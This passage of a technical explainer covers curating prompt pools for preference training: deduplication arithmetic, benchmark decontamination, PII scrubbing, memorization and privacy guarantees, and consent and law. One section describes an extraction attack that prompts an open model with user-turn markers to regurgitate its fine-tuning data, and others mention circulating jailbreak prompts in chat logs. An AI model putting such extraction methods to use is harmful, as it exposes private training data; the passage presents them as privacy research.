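With 20 bands of five numbers, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, chance of agreeing on any one band. The chance that the pair disagrees on all 20 is about 0.0004, so the program catches 99.96% of such pairs. It also catches about 47% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5 and 5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.3. Ten bands of ten numbers would catch only 1% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5, but also only 68% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. The program can calculate the exact similarity of each pair it catches, so a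 false alarm only adds computing time, while a missed pair stays in the pool.

Comparing five-word sequences works better for documents than for short prompts. A 12-word question contains eight of these sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The two versions share three of their 13 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.23, and the program catches such pairs only about 1% of the time. The same change to a 300-word prompt leaves a similarity of 0.97. The median open question in InstructGPT had 18 tokens, so a developer needs either shorter sequences or a separate test for prompts this short.

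The method that needs the most computation uses a language model to convert every prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and flags pairs whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. It can match "How do I reverse a list in Python?" with a request to flip the order of a Python list. But it may also match a question about taking ibuprofen with alcohol to one about taking ibuprofen with antidepressants, which needs a different answer. Deleting either would lose a useful comparison, so this method is better for suggesting duplicates than for removing them automatically.

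### InstructGPT's rules

OpenAI used simple methods to reduce duplication among the InstructGPT prompts, but its descriptions of them conflict. The main text of the March 2022 edition of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a check for prompts that share a long common prefix and a limit of 200 prompts per user ID, while the appendix gives the limit as roughly 200 per organization. In the main text of the NeurIPS conference edition, OpenAI says only that it deduplicated prompts "heuristically". Its appendix describes a containment check instead of a prefix check, again with a limit of roughly 200 prompts per organization.

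These differences affect what the pool could contain. A prefix test finds most template families, but a containment test leaves them largely intact, so outsiders can't tell how many remained without knowing which test was used. If 30 people at one company used the Playground, a limit of 200 prompts per user would let in up to 6,000 of their prompts, while the same limit per organization would let in only 200.

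Limiting the number of prompts per customer also reduces repetition that similarity tests miss, such as one customer's 3,000 differently worded requests for the same kind of advertisement. A limit of 200 is still loose, because the average customer in the training data contributed about five comparison prompts, and a customer at the limit would contribute nearly 40 times as many. Limits are harder to apply to logs such as WildChat, whose visitors had no accounts. IP addresses are an unreliable substitute because an office may share one and a person may use several.

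OpenAI also kept each contributor's prompts together when it divided the data into training, validation and test sets. If an advertising agency sends 100 variations on one template and the developer randomly assigns 80 to training and 20 to testing, each test prompt has 80 near-copies in the training data. A reward model that has learned only what raters like in that agency's ads will then appear to judge advertising well in general. OpenAI gives a similar reason in its appendix, where it says it wanted the validation set to contain different use cases from the training set. Colleagues often share templates, so this is a reason to split by organization.

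Neither kind of split keeps all copies of a publicly circulating text on the same side. In WildChat, 531 different users submitted the same jailbreak, and they would end up on both sides. A developer can prevent this by grouping near-duplicates before dividing the data, then keeping each group and each user on one side.

Keeping customers together can make a validation set less informative than its size suggests. In InstructGPT's comparison data, the average customer in the validation set contributed 27.96 prompts. The 14,399 validation prompts from customers therefore came from only about 515 customers, a tenth as many as in the training set. If the reward model's errors on two prompts from the same customer have a correlation of 0.2, the 14,399 prompts are worth about as much as

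$$\frac{14{,}399}{1 + (27.96 - 1)\times 0.2} \approx 2{,}250$$

independent ones. The correlation here is only an assumption. The final test set, on which labelers judged the finished models, had 1.81 prompts per customer and so was much less exposed to this problem.

### Template families and real demand

Researchers have handled repetition in public logs very differently. Zheng and colleagues kept all the duplicates in LMSYS-Chat-1M, including the template prompts that scripts had probably submitted, to reflect real-world use. The duplicates do reflect it if real-world use means the messages the site received, but they give a script that sends 5,000 messages 5,000 times the weight of a person who asks one question, which is a poor basis for a target distribution.

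Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used WildChat prompts to study unexpected behavior in language models. The prompts included large sets of nearly identical automated messages, such as requests from image-generation and data-labelling bots. To remove most of this repetition, they grouped prompts by the first 100 characters of the user's text, ignoring differences in spacing, and kept at most five from each group. Keeping five instead of one preserves some of the variation in what people or bots insert into the template.

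Karvonen and colleagues also had a financial reason to avoid repeats, though they weren't collecting human preferences. Each full investigation of a behavior cost them about $1.90. Their rule of grouping by the first 100 characters needs some adjustment for a preference pool. They had also excluded transcripts of fewer than 400 characters. For a question shorter than 100 characters, their rule is the same as exact matching, so "Write a poem about cats" and "Write a poem about dogs" would count as unrelated.

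Removing repetition also removes information about how often people want each kind of help. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 prompts are requests to correct an email's grammar, and deduplication keeps 300 of these and 6,000 of the other 7,000. The share of grammar requests in the prompt distribution μ drops from 30% to less than 5%, although users want this help as much as before.

As with task categories, a developer can correct for this with weights. If u different people sent prompts in a family and the developer keeps k of them, each one gets the weight

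$$w = \frac{u}{k}$$

A bot that sent 2,000 prompts counts as one user, so its five remaining prompts get a weight of 0.2 each. If 1,500 people sent the grammar request, five remaining prompts would need a weight of 300 each, and the reward model would depend too heavily on five emails. Keeping more prompts from families with many users solves this. With 39 prompts, roughly the square root of 1,500, the weight falls to about 38 each. This method requires a log that identifies users at least approximately, and the developer has to count them before deleting the copies.

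### Matching prompts to benchmark questions

Benchmark questions get into logs partly because people use them to try out chatbots. Zheng and colleagues describe most visitors to the LMSYS site as hobbyists and researchers interested in testing the latest models. If raters compare answers to one of these questions, they will often prefer the correct answer, and the policy is trained on the solution to a question later used to evaluate it. Its benchmark score can rise without any improvement on other questions. Removing such prompts is called decontamination.

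*Tulu 3* describes a rule for finding benchmark questions in training data. The team compared only the users' side of each conversation, because developers often replace the answers in a dataset with new ones. A token in a benchmark question counts as matched if it belongs to a run of eight tokens that also occurs in a training prompt. A question overlaps with a training prompt if more than 50% of the question's tokens match that prompt. A training dataset counts as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the questions in any one benchmark, which means at least five questions in a benchmark of 200, or 281 in a benchmark of 14,000.

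Suppose a test question has 20 tokens and a training prompt differs from it only in the tenth. The first nine tokens and the last ten all belong to shared runs of eight tokens, so 19 of the 20 match and the rule flags the prompt. The rule can therefore find mathematics problems in which only a number has changed, and the Tulu 3 paper reports catching such cases. But if the fifth, twelfth and eighteenth tokens differ, the longest shared run is six tokens, so none count as matches even though 17 of the 20 are the same.

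The team removed every dataset contaminated with the benchmarks it had reserved for final testing. When a dataset overlapped with a benchmark used during development, the team removed the whole dataset if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching prompts. Repeated rounds of decontamination slightly lowered average scores during work on the supervised fine-tuning mix. Leaked questions may have inflated the earlier scores, but the removed data may also have taught the model useful skills, and the two effects can't be distinguished from the averages alone.

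*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a faster variation on this idea, a program called decon, which samples word sequences at regular intervals from each training document. When one matches a benchmark, decon counts how many neighboring sequences on both sides also match, and discards the document if enough do. The Olmo team used it on data from the middle of training, before any preference comparisons, but the Jais 3 team ran it on fine-tuning data and removed 3,272 samples from 33 datasets.

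Some matches are false alarms. Two different multiple-choice questions can have identical answer options, and many exams contain the same instructions. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open dataset for training language models, filters out such standard wording before looking for shared runs of 13 words. It also ignores runs that occur in a benchmark's own training questions, which developers may legitimately use. Quotations also cause false alarms. In *Jais 3*, about half of the matches from Arabic Wikipedia were religious texts that both the article and the test question quoted. A person can recognize these cases by reading the flagged prompts, but not from an overlap score alone.

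### Leaks in public prompt collections

The Tulu 3 team found benchmark questions in many public collections that developers use for post-training. The table shows some of the larger overlaps.

| Prompt collection | Benchmark | What it tests | Share of the benchmark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval | Chat | 46.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | HumanEval | Programming | 17.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 10.3% |
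| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Do-Anything-Now | Resistance to jailbreaks | 90.3% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | Chat | 19.2% |
| ShareGPT | TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 19.1% |
| Open Assistant 2 (English) | AlpacaEval | Chat | 18.3% |
| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | Do-Anything-Now | Resistance to jailbreaks | 54.0% |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | Programming | 70.7% |

These percentages measure how much of the benchmark appears in the collection. WildChat's GPT-4 conversations contain more than half of Do-Anything-Now, but the team had to remove only 5.4% of those conversations to eliminate the overlap with its safety tests. The overlap makes the safety score misleading whether or not users copied the benchmark. Researchers built Do-Anything-Now from jailbreaks that were already circulating, so the same texts could have reached WildChat independently.

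Removing these jailbreaks takes away examples of the attacks that people copy most, which the assistant should learn to resist. A developer may do better to keep them in the training pool and test the model on newer attacks that it hasn't trained on.

The leaks also weaken some comparisons between prompt sources. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that LMSYS-Chat-1M might contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, the two benchmarks they used to test their fine-tuned models. The MT-Bench score they took as a sign of good prompts could therefore partly reflect leaked questions.

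Preference datasets can pick up benchmark questions from the datasets they are built from. The original UltraFeedback included questions taken directly from TruthfulQA, so a model trained on it could see test questions during training. *Tulu 3* describes using a decontaminated subset of 41,635 UltraFeedback prompts, which excludes the ShareGPT portion for licensing reasons. ShareGPT also overlaps with TruthfulQA, so removing only the questions taken directly from the benchmark might have left others behind. HelpSteer2, which also uses ShareGPT prompts, may have inherited the same questions. A record of where each prompt came from makes such indirect leaks much easier to trace.

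A higher TruthfulQA score after preference training does not by itself show a leak, however. The eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model scored 46.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 56.1 after DPO on the decontaminated mix. The 70-billion-parameter model rose from 55.7 to 67.9. Some leaked questions may have escaped the filter, but preference training can probably also improve truthfulness on questions the model has not seen. To estimate the effect of a leak, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the overlapping prompts.

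### Rephrased and translated questions

A rephrased question can have the same answer as the original without sharing a run of eight tokens with it, and a translated question almost never shares one. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that models trained on rephrased questions from MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K reached GPT-4's level on those benchmarks. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should treat rephrased questions as contamination. Using their own detection method, they also found previously unreported overlaps in widely used training sets.

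They deliberately trained on rephrased test questions, a much heavier exposure than a few copies in a large pool. At the other extreme, *DataComp-LM* (2024) examined a seven-billion-parameter model trained on a very large collection of web pages. On most benchmarks, including MMLU, the model scored about the same on the full test as on the questions without detected overlap. That comparison accounts only for copies the matching method could detect, so rephrased questions may have remained in the "clean" part. Preference training probably falls between the two cases. Its datasets are small, so each leaked question makes up a larger share, and the Olmo team cites earlier research suggesting that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

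Embedding similarity can help find rephrased questions, even across languages if the embedding model supports them. But the Tulu 3 team found it hard to distinguish a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject this way. For example, a user's question about percentages can resemble a GSM8K problem without being a version of it.

*Optimsyn* (2026) describes a newer test, which used the Tulu team's toolkit to check data against medical benchmarks. Embedding similarity gave a higher contamination estimate than exact text matching for MedQA (0.009 versus 0.000), but a lower one than matching shared runs of five tokens for PubMed (0.003 versus 0.005). These rates are all low, and determining which method was right would require a human check of the flagged items.

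A developer can combine the methods by using embeddings to find the five closest test questions for each prompt, then asking a strong language model whether any of them is the same question in different words. For 50,000 prompts, that takes 250,000 short judgments, and a person can review the positive ones. Translating prompts into the benchmark's language first would help where the embedding model is weak. The method can't find questions from a private benchmark the developer hasn't seen, so whoever runs that benchmark has to check for leaks or write new questions after the developer finishes collecting prompts.

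## Removing personal information

A prompt that gets through deduplication and decontamination may still contain somebody's name, address or medical history. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this information can get out. Annotators read it while comparing answers, and the trained model may later repeat it to a stranger. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. For example, annotators still see the information when a training method prevents memorization, because they read the prompts before training starts.

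Developers mostly look for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses and account numbers. Whether they have permission to use a prompt is a separate legal question, even after they remove the PII.

### How a scrubbing pipeline works

The simplest method is to search for patterns. An email address contains an @ sign followed by a domain, and the last digit of a card number is a check digit that a program can calculate from the others. Names don't follow such patterns, so developers usually turn next to named-entity recognition, in which a model uses the surrounding words to label people, places and organizations. The model can label "Paris" as a person in "Paris forgot her keys" and as a city in "the train to Paris". Developers then add custom rules for anything these methods miss, such as a bank's own format for customer numbers.

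Once the program finds an item, the developer can mask it with a label such as "[NAME]", replace it with an invented equivalent, or drop the whole prompt.

Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and URLs from WildChat. They used Presidio, Microsoft's framework for removing personal information, together with custom rules and spaCy, a language-processing library that recognized the names. They list ten languages that this process covered, although WildChat contains at least 68. They also replaced each IP address with a hash, but acknowledged that researchers could use the hashes and browser details to link one user's conversations. If someone mentions their employer in one conversation, their town in another and an illness in a third, linking the three reveals much more than any one of them.

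For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues instead tried to remove whole conversations that contained PII and left the rest unchanged. However, Yu and colleagues report that LMSYS-Chat-1M also has real people's names redacted, so the two approaches overlap somewhat.

Dropping whole prompts avoids leaving gaps in the text, but it changes the mix of tasks. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) detected PII in 48% of WildChat's translation requests and 16% of its code-editing requests. If a pool had equal numbers of both and the developer dropped every flagged prompt, the remaining pool would have about 62 translation requests for every 100 code-editing requests.

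Every detector misses some PII. Suppose 10% of 100,000 prompts contain PII and a detector catches 95% of them. It misses 500 prompts. That number could be higher if the 95% rate applies to individual items of PII rather than whole prompts. If each of the 10,000 prompts contains three items and the detector finds each one independently 95% of the time, it misses at least one item in about 1,400 prompts. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 90,000 prompts without PII, the developer masks or drops 4,500 prompts unnecessarily.

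A 95% success rate may also be optimistic. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 missed at least one piece of personal information in more than 20% of documents, even though it did far better than existing automatic tools. Newer models probably miss less. People can check the text too. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI asked annotators to remove personal information from InstructGPT's prompts, but those annotators then saw what the process was meant to hide.

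### What scrubbing left behind

Mireshghallah and colleagues examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, one per IP address, after Zhao's team had scrubbed the data. Using a commercial detector from Microsoft's Azure service, they found some kind of PII in more than 70% of users' queries. They observed that Presidio often misses PII that isn't neatly formatted.

The 70% figure greatly overstates how many people the data exposes. Most of the detected items were names of people and organizations, including characters in the stories that many WildChat users ask for. The detector also made mistakes with code, such as labelling the expression "object.id" as a web address. None of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were bank account numbers, but most were access tokens for online services, which are also private. Its labels were more reliable for the rarer kinds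 of PII, including email and home addresses. When the researchers checked these by hand, almost all the labels were correct, and many of the items belonged to real people. One string labelled as a passport number was a real passport number.

Yu and colleagues similarly checked the 33,000 LMSYS conversations with users' votes, which are preference data. The LMSYS team had also tried to remove all conversations with PII from this collection. After removing duplicates and short prompts, Yu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to search the remaining 12,472 prompts. It flagged more than 6,000 pieces of text, in over 20% of the prompts. People reviewed 150 flagged pieces in each of six categories and judged between 21% (full names) and 41% (job titles) to be sensitive information about real people. These rates imply at least 1,200 sensitive pieces, not counting any that GPT-3.5 missed.

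Even a perfect PII detector would miss much of what people want to keep private. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic outside the usual PII categories. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, and another wrote about feeling lonely during their parents' divorce. WildChat's anonymity may have attracted more of these disclosures, as well as more harmful messages.

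Such details can identify a person in combination, even if no single one does. Suppose someone in a town of 50,000 mentions being a nurse, having twins and having recently moved from Portugal. If one resident in 200 is a nurse, one in 100 has twins and one in 50 is a recent arrival from Portugal, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of residents who fit all three is

$$\frac{50{,}000}{200 \times 100 \times 50} = 0.05$$

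The writer is very probably the only person who fits all three facts, so a neighbor or colleague who reads the prompt could recognize them. None of the three facts is on a standard list of identifiers, and if a developer removed every fact of this kind, little would remain of many requests for advice.

### What masking does to a task

Masking does little harm to a question about Python signed with a name, but more when the personal details are part of the task. Suppose a user asks for help editing a letter in which Maria Keller asks her landlord, Tom Brandt, to return a deposit to her sister Anna. If the program replaces all three names with "[NAME]", the text given to the policy and the rater no longer shows who should get the money. Numbered labels such as "[NAME 1]" solve this problem, but they still hide whether the letter should begin "Dear Mr" or "Dear Ms".

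Translation depends even more on such details. One of the prompts that Yu and colleagues masked for publication asks for an idiomatic, formal Italian version of a business email whose sender appears only as "xxx". Italian adjectives and participles often change with the gender of the person they describe, so a rater cannot tell which of two translations is right. Some other tasks become impossible once the developer masks the personal information. For a different experiment, the same researchers invented prompts that ask which state a phone number belongs to, or how to convert an address into a structured format.

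Masking can also affect the finished model. If every letter in the training data uses bracketed labels, the reward model never learns how raters react to a misspelled name or a wrong title. The policy may start to write "[NAME]" in letters for users who supplied their names.

Substitution avoids most of these problems if the program uses the same invented name throughout a conversation, including in earlier answers. A name the detector missed is also harder to notice among invented ones. But the substitutes have to be consistent with each other. A new city needs a matching postcode, and if the program changes the date a tenant moved out, it must also change the deadline for returning the deposit. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how masking or substitution changes raters' choices, so it is hard to say how much useful data a developer loses with each.

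### How often models repeat preference data

The risk that a model will repeat a prompt depends on which stage of training used the prompt. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) had a model write 6,554 Python examples and used them at different stages of training. About half of the examples that opened a file contained an invented file path with a person's name in it. They gave the trained model the beginning of an example and checked whether it produced the original continuation, allowing a difference of about a tenth of the text. To rule out chance matches, they counted an example as memorized only if a model that had not trained on it failed the same test.

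| How the model was trained on the data | Code examples memorized | File paths repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Identity preference optimization, 2B model | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Identity preference optimization, 7B model | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO, also trains the policy directly on comparisons. Pappu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model is safer for sensitive preference data. This makes sense because the policy then never trains on the comparisons and receives only a score for each of its own answers. But the evidence is stronger for code than for personal details, since direct training made the model repeat only 0.6% of the file paths. The comparison also mixes two model families, with Gemini Nano in the first two rows and Gemma in the last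 two.

The table measures continuations, which correspond to answers, but the personal details in preference data come from the prompts. In the DPO loss, the prompt x appears only as the condition in π(y|x), so training changes the probability of the answers but doesn't directly teach the model to write the prompt. The model mainly learns personal details when an answer repeats them, as an edited letter does. Pappu and colleagues also tested prompts from the reinforcement learning stage, and the model memorized fewer than 0.5% of them after 70 passes through the data.

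Supervised fine-tuning is riskier, and later training doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorized from it. Of 319 code examples that a model had memorized by the end of this stage, 43% to 47% were still memorized after reinforcement learning. The model repeated 54.8% of the file paths before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it repeated the same share when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was strong, and 12.6% when the penalty was weak. A developer who uses the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning and for comparisons should therefore scrub them thoroughly before the first use.

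Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that models can also reproduce training prompts without being given the beginning of one. They prompted OLMo 2 a million times with only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model wrote the user's message itself. They then used embeddings to search its supervised fine-tuning data for the closest match to each message. This revealed at least ten times as much memorized material as comparing the text directly. They also recovered some training questions word for word from a second model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. That training had made the model about a million times more likely to produce some of the questions than the original model was.

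The tenfold figure is a poor measure of privacy risk, because the researchers wanted to know whether a competitor could reuse the data. They count a multiple-choice question as memorized even if most of its options have changed, since it is just as useful for training. A letter with a different name and phone number would also count as memorized, but it would reveal nothing about the original sender. The attack also requires control over the markers around a message, which users of closed models don't normally have. Barbero and colleagues did not try to extract OLMo 2's preference data, which contains about 378,000 examples.

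Barbero and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both found that models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated. Yu and colleagues took 180,000 real prompts and added six containing invented phone numbers or addresses, two of them once, two ten times and two 100 times. They then trained a model to write similar prompts. This is close to a worst case, because the model trains directly on the prompt text. Given the words that came before each invented detail, the model completed all four that had been repeated but neither of the two that had appeared once. Removing near-duplicates therefore protects privacy as well as saving money on comparisons.

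A model can also reveal that a conversation was in its training data without repeating any of it. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, trained a two-billion-parameter model with DPO and checked how much its preference for the chosen answer had grown. Given one comparison used in training and one that wasn't, this test ranked the used one higher about 80% of the time. When they added comparisons in which the rejected answer disclosed an invented identifier, the rate fell to about 60%, though not for every kind of data. Each test set contained at most 100 comparisons from the training run, so the estimates are rough. An attacker would also need the prompt, both answers and the model's probabilities, and so would already know what the user wrote.

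Preference prompts therefore probably expose more personal information to raters than through the model's memorization. If three raters judge answers to each of the 500 prompts that got through in the earlier example, they read somebody's personal information 1,500 times. If the model memorized 0.5% of those prompts, it would memorize only two or three.

### Synthetic prompts with a privacy guarantee

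Yu and colleagues address both exposures by replacing users' prompts with synthetic ones before annotators see anything. Their guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any single prompt can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one prompt, M the procedure applied to them, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

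$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure, here 5 × 10⁻⁷. Yu's team used two main settings, ε = 2.91 and ε = 5.98. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the data included a particular prompt, the synthetic prompts can raise that to at most 95% in the first setting and 99.7% in the second, ignoring δ. The second guarantee is therefore weak in the worst case. But in practice, the private models revealed none of the six invented secrets, even those repeated 100 times.

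The guarantee applies to each prompt, not each person, and ε grows in proportion to the number of prompts that contain the same secret. If a user mentions their phone number in ten prompts, an ε of 2.91 becomes about 29, which guarantees almost nothing. Limiting the number of prompts per user helps, but OpenAI's limit of 200 for InstructGPT would be far too high for this purpose.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on 180,000 real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. At each training step, they capped the influence of every prompt and added random noise, so that the model learned what prompts are generally like but very little about any single one. They then used the model to generate a million synthetic prompts.

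The noise gave the synthetic prompts a somewhat different mix of topics from the real ones, so the second stage corrected the proportions. A program sorted the synthetic prompts into 1,000 clusters by meaning, counted how many real prompts were closest to each cluster, and added noise to every count. The researchers then sampled synthetic prompts to match the noisy counts. This used very little of the privacy budget, raising ε from 5.94 to 5.98.

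To measure the loss of quality, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each set of prompts and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the results. GPT-4 then compared that model with one trained on FLAN, a public collection of standard language tasks.

| Training prompts | ε | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real | No guarantee | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, corrected proportions | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, corrected proportions | 2.91 | 65.6% |
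| Synthetic, uncorrected | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Real, with private training | 5.94 | 60.7% |

The synthetic prompts scored only one to three percentage points lower than real ones. Correcting the proportions mattered more than relaxing the guarantee, since the corrected prompts did better under the stricter guarantee of 2.91 than the uncorrected ones did under the looser 5.94. Training privately on the real prompts gave the worst result in the table, and annotators would still have had to read them. On AlpacaEval, the gap was slightly larger, with win rates of 71.6% for synthetic prompts and 74.2% for real ones.

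These results are encouraging, but they don't show that synthetic prompts work for collecting preferences. Yu and colleagues also used them for reinforcement learning, with results similar to those from real prompts, but the reward model came from existing public data. Nobody compared answers to the synthetic prompts by hand. The researchers had also excluded conversations with redacted names, so the 180,000 real prompts probably underrepresented letters and emails, for which a substitute would be most useful.

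*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) adds calibrated randomness during training to formally protect preferences, and reports results comparable to ordinary DPO. But the protection applies to each record separately, not to all of a user's records together, and raters would still see the prompts.

Synthetic prompts also represent rare requests poorly. Yu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each cluster's count. This hardly matters for an average cluster of 180 real prompts, but a cluster of 20 could easily be counted as 5 or 35. Synthetic prompts may be a good replacement for real ones on common but sensitive subjects, such as health, but for rare subjects a developer might do better with anonymized briefs like those OpenAI based on its waiting list.

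## Consent and law on using user conversations

Even after removing personal information from a prompt, a developer needs the sender's permission or another legal basis to show it to raters or train a model on it.

### How developers have asked for permission

OpenAI showed InstructGPT's customers an alert about training on their prompts every time they used the interface, and repeated it in a Slack channel for developers. Customers were unlikely to miss the alert, but it didn't give them a choice. It also reached only the person typing. For example, one of OpenAI's made-up customer prompts is a request to summarize a support chat, and the person complaining in that chat would not have seen the alert.

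WildChat's visitors had to accept two agreements before they could use the chatbot. The first allowed Zhao and colleagues to collect their messages and device details, use them for research and product development, share them with third parties, and keep them as long as necessary. The second, in a separate window, asked visitors to confirm that the team could publish or share their data. This is the clearest request of those described here, because the second window covered only publication, the hardest step to undo. But visitors had no accounts, so someone who later changed their mind would struggle to prove which conversations were theirs, and the team could not recall copies that others had downloaded.

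Zheng and colleagues released conversations under the terms of use that visitors to the LMSYS site had to accept. Publication was one condition among others, and people seldom read such terms, so accepting them is weaker evidence that visitors understood this condition than separate consent would be.

Consumer chat products mostly don't ask before they start. They switch permission on and let the user switch it off.

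### What the companies' terms allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 privacy policies, notices and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon because its written policies did not mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot.

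The table combines King and colleagues' findings with information from OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages. The entries for Google and Meta describe policies from May 2025, which may have changed. A dash means the researchers give no finding for that company, although they found that developers typically exclude business customers' data.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
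| Consumer chats | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains by default | Trains by default, with no clear opt-out |
| Business accounts | No training unless the organization opts in | No training unless the customer allows it or sends feedback | – | – |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user chooses | As long as Meta needs it |
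| Human review | Staff and contractors may read chats to improve models, unless the user has opted out | Not specified | Reviewers read some chats, which Google keeps for three years | Not specified |
| Feedback clicks | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | May train on feedback | Not specified |

King and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Google lets users opt out. Their summary table lists an opt-out for Google, but they write in the text that neither Google nor Meta offers a clear way to opt out.

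Opting out also has limits. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that an opt-out applies only to new conversations. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, including any personal information in earlier messages. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI may use opted-out users' conversations from sessions under its Daybreak program, which gives approved users access for sensitive cybersecurity work. The coding product Codex has a separate setting for the files and other context around a task, and the ChatGPT opt-out does not change it. Users can keep a single conversation out of training by opening a temporary chat, which OpenAI may store for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

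Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users had explicitly agreed. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless users opted out. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up and gave them until October 8, 2025 to accept the new terms and decide about training. After that date, they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. The training terms applied to new chats and any old ones that users resumed.

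A pop-up that requires an answer is much more visible than a menu setting and probably leads more people to refuse. The change also extended retention to five years for users who allow training. According to ConductAtlas, an automated log of policy changes, a newer revision took effect on July 8, 2026. It reportedly expanded the description of how Anthropic trains on conversations and added categories of data such as biometric checks of age and identity.

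OpenAI drew prompts for InstructGPT from its API, but since March 1, 2023, it has not trained on data that customers send through the API unless they opt in. Organizations can choose to share feedback, test data or ordinary API traffic for each project separately. A team repeating the InstructGPT project today would have to recruit organizations willing to opt in or use consumer chats instead.

### Permission to train and permission to read

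Users who leave OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" setting on may not realize that people may read their conversations, though OpenAI explains this in its help pages. OpenAI allows authorized staff and outside service providers to see conversations for four purposes, including improving its models, and it may send selected portions to providers for data annotation. It requires providers to keep the conversations confidential and logs every access. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review. Google gives its users a similar warning.

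These warnings leave users to protect their own privacy, though they may need to mention an illness to get useful advice about it. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider reporters that they routinely saw information that identified users. According to King and colleagues, the reporters identified at least one person from chat data the workers shared. The report concerns one company and does not show how often this happens, but it does show that contractors can receive identifiable chats, which scrubbing is supposed to prevent.

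A more honest request to use conversations for preference data would mention the rater. A developer could ask, "May we show this conversation to a reviewer outside the company?" after the user finishes a chat, so the user would know exactly what they were sharing. More people would presumably refuse, particularly after discussing their health or relationships, and the developer would lose some of the prompts that annotators find hardest to invent.

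### American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which King and colleagues consider the broadest state law, lets companies collect personal data but requires them to describe what they collect. It also gives residents rights over their data, including the rights to see, correct and delete it and to limit the use of sensitive information, such as health details and the contents of emails and text messages. The right to limit use is awkward for chatbot companies because people often paste an email into a prompt and ask for a reply. To honor such a request, a company has to recognize the sensitive parts of free text.

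The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises. King and colleagues count three cases in which it made companies delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on it. None involved a large language model developer. If the commission applied the same remedy to one, the developer could have to delete a model because of a few thousand improperly collected prompts, even though training the model cost far more than collecting them.

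Courts can also require companies to keep data they have promised to delete. In 2025, during a lawsuit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations indefinitely, including those users deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the order as covering the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with API customers who had no zero-retention agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions.

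OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. That October, OpenAI reported that it still held some data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it. Only a small legal and security team could access this data, and only to meet legal obligations, so the order did not give OpenAI extra prompts to train on. But a chat that a user deleted in July 2025 did not disappear within 30 days as the user might have expected, and OpenAI could not have warned them of this in advance on a consent screen.

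### Consent and legitimate interest in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. One basis is consent, which people must give freely and through a clear action. They must also be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A setting that is on by default does not count as consent, because the user has taken no action.

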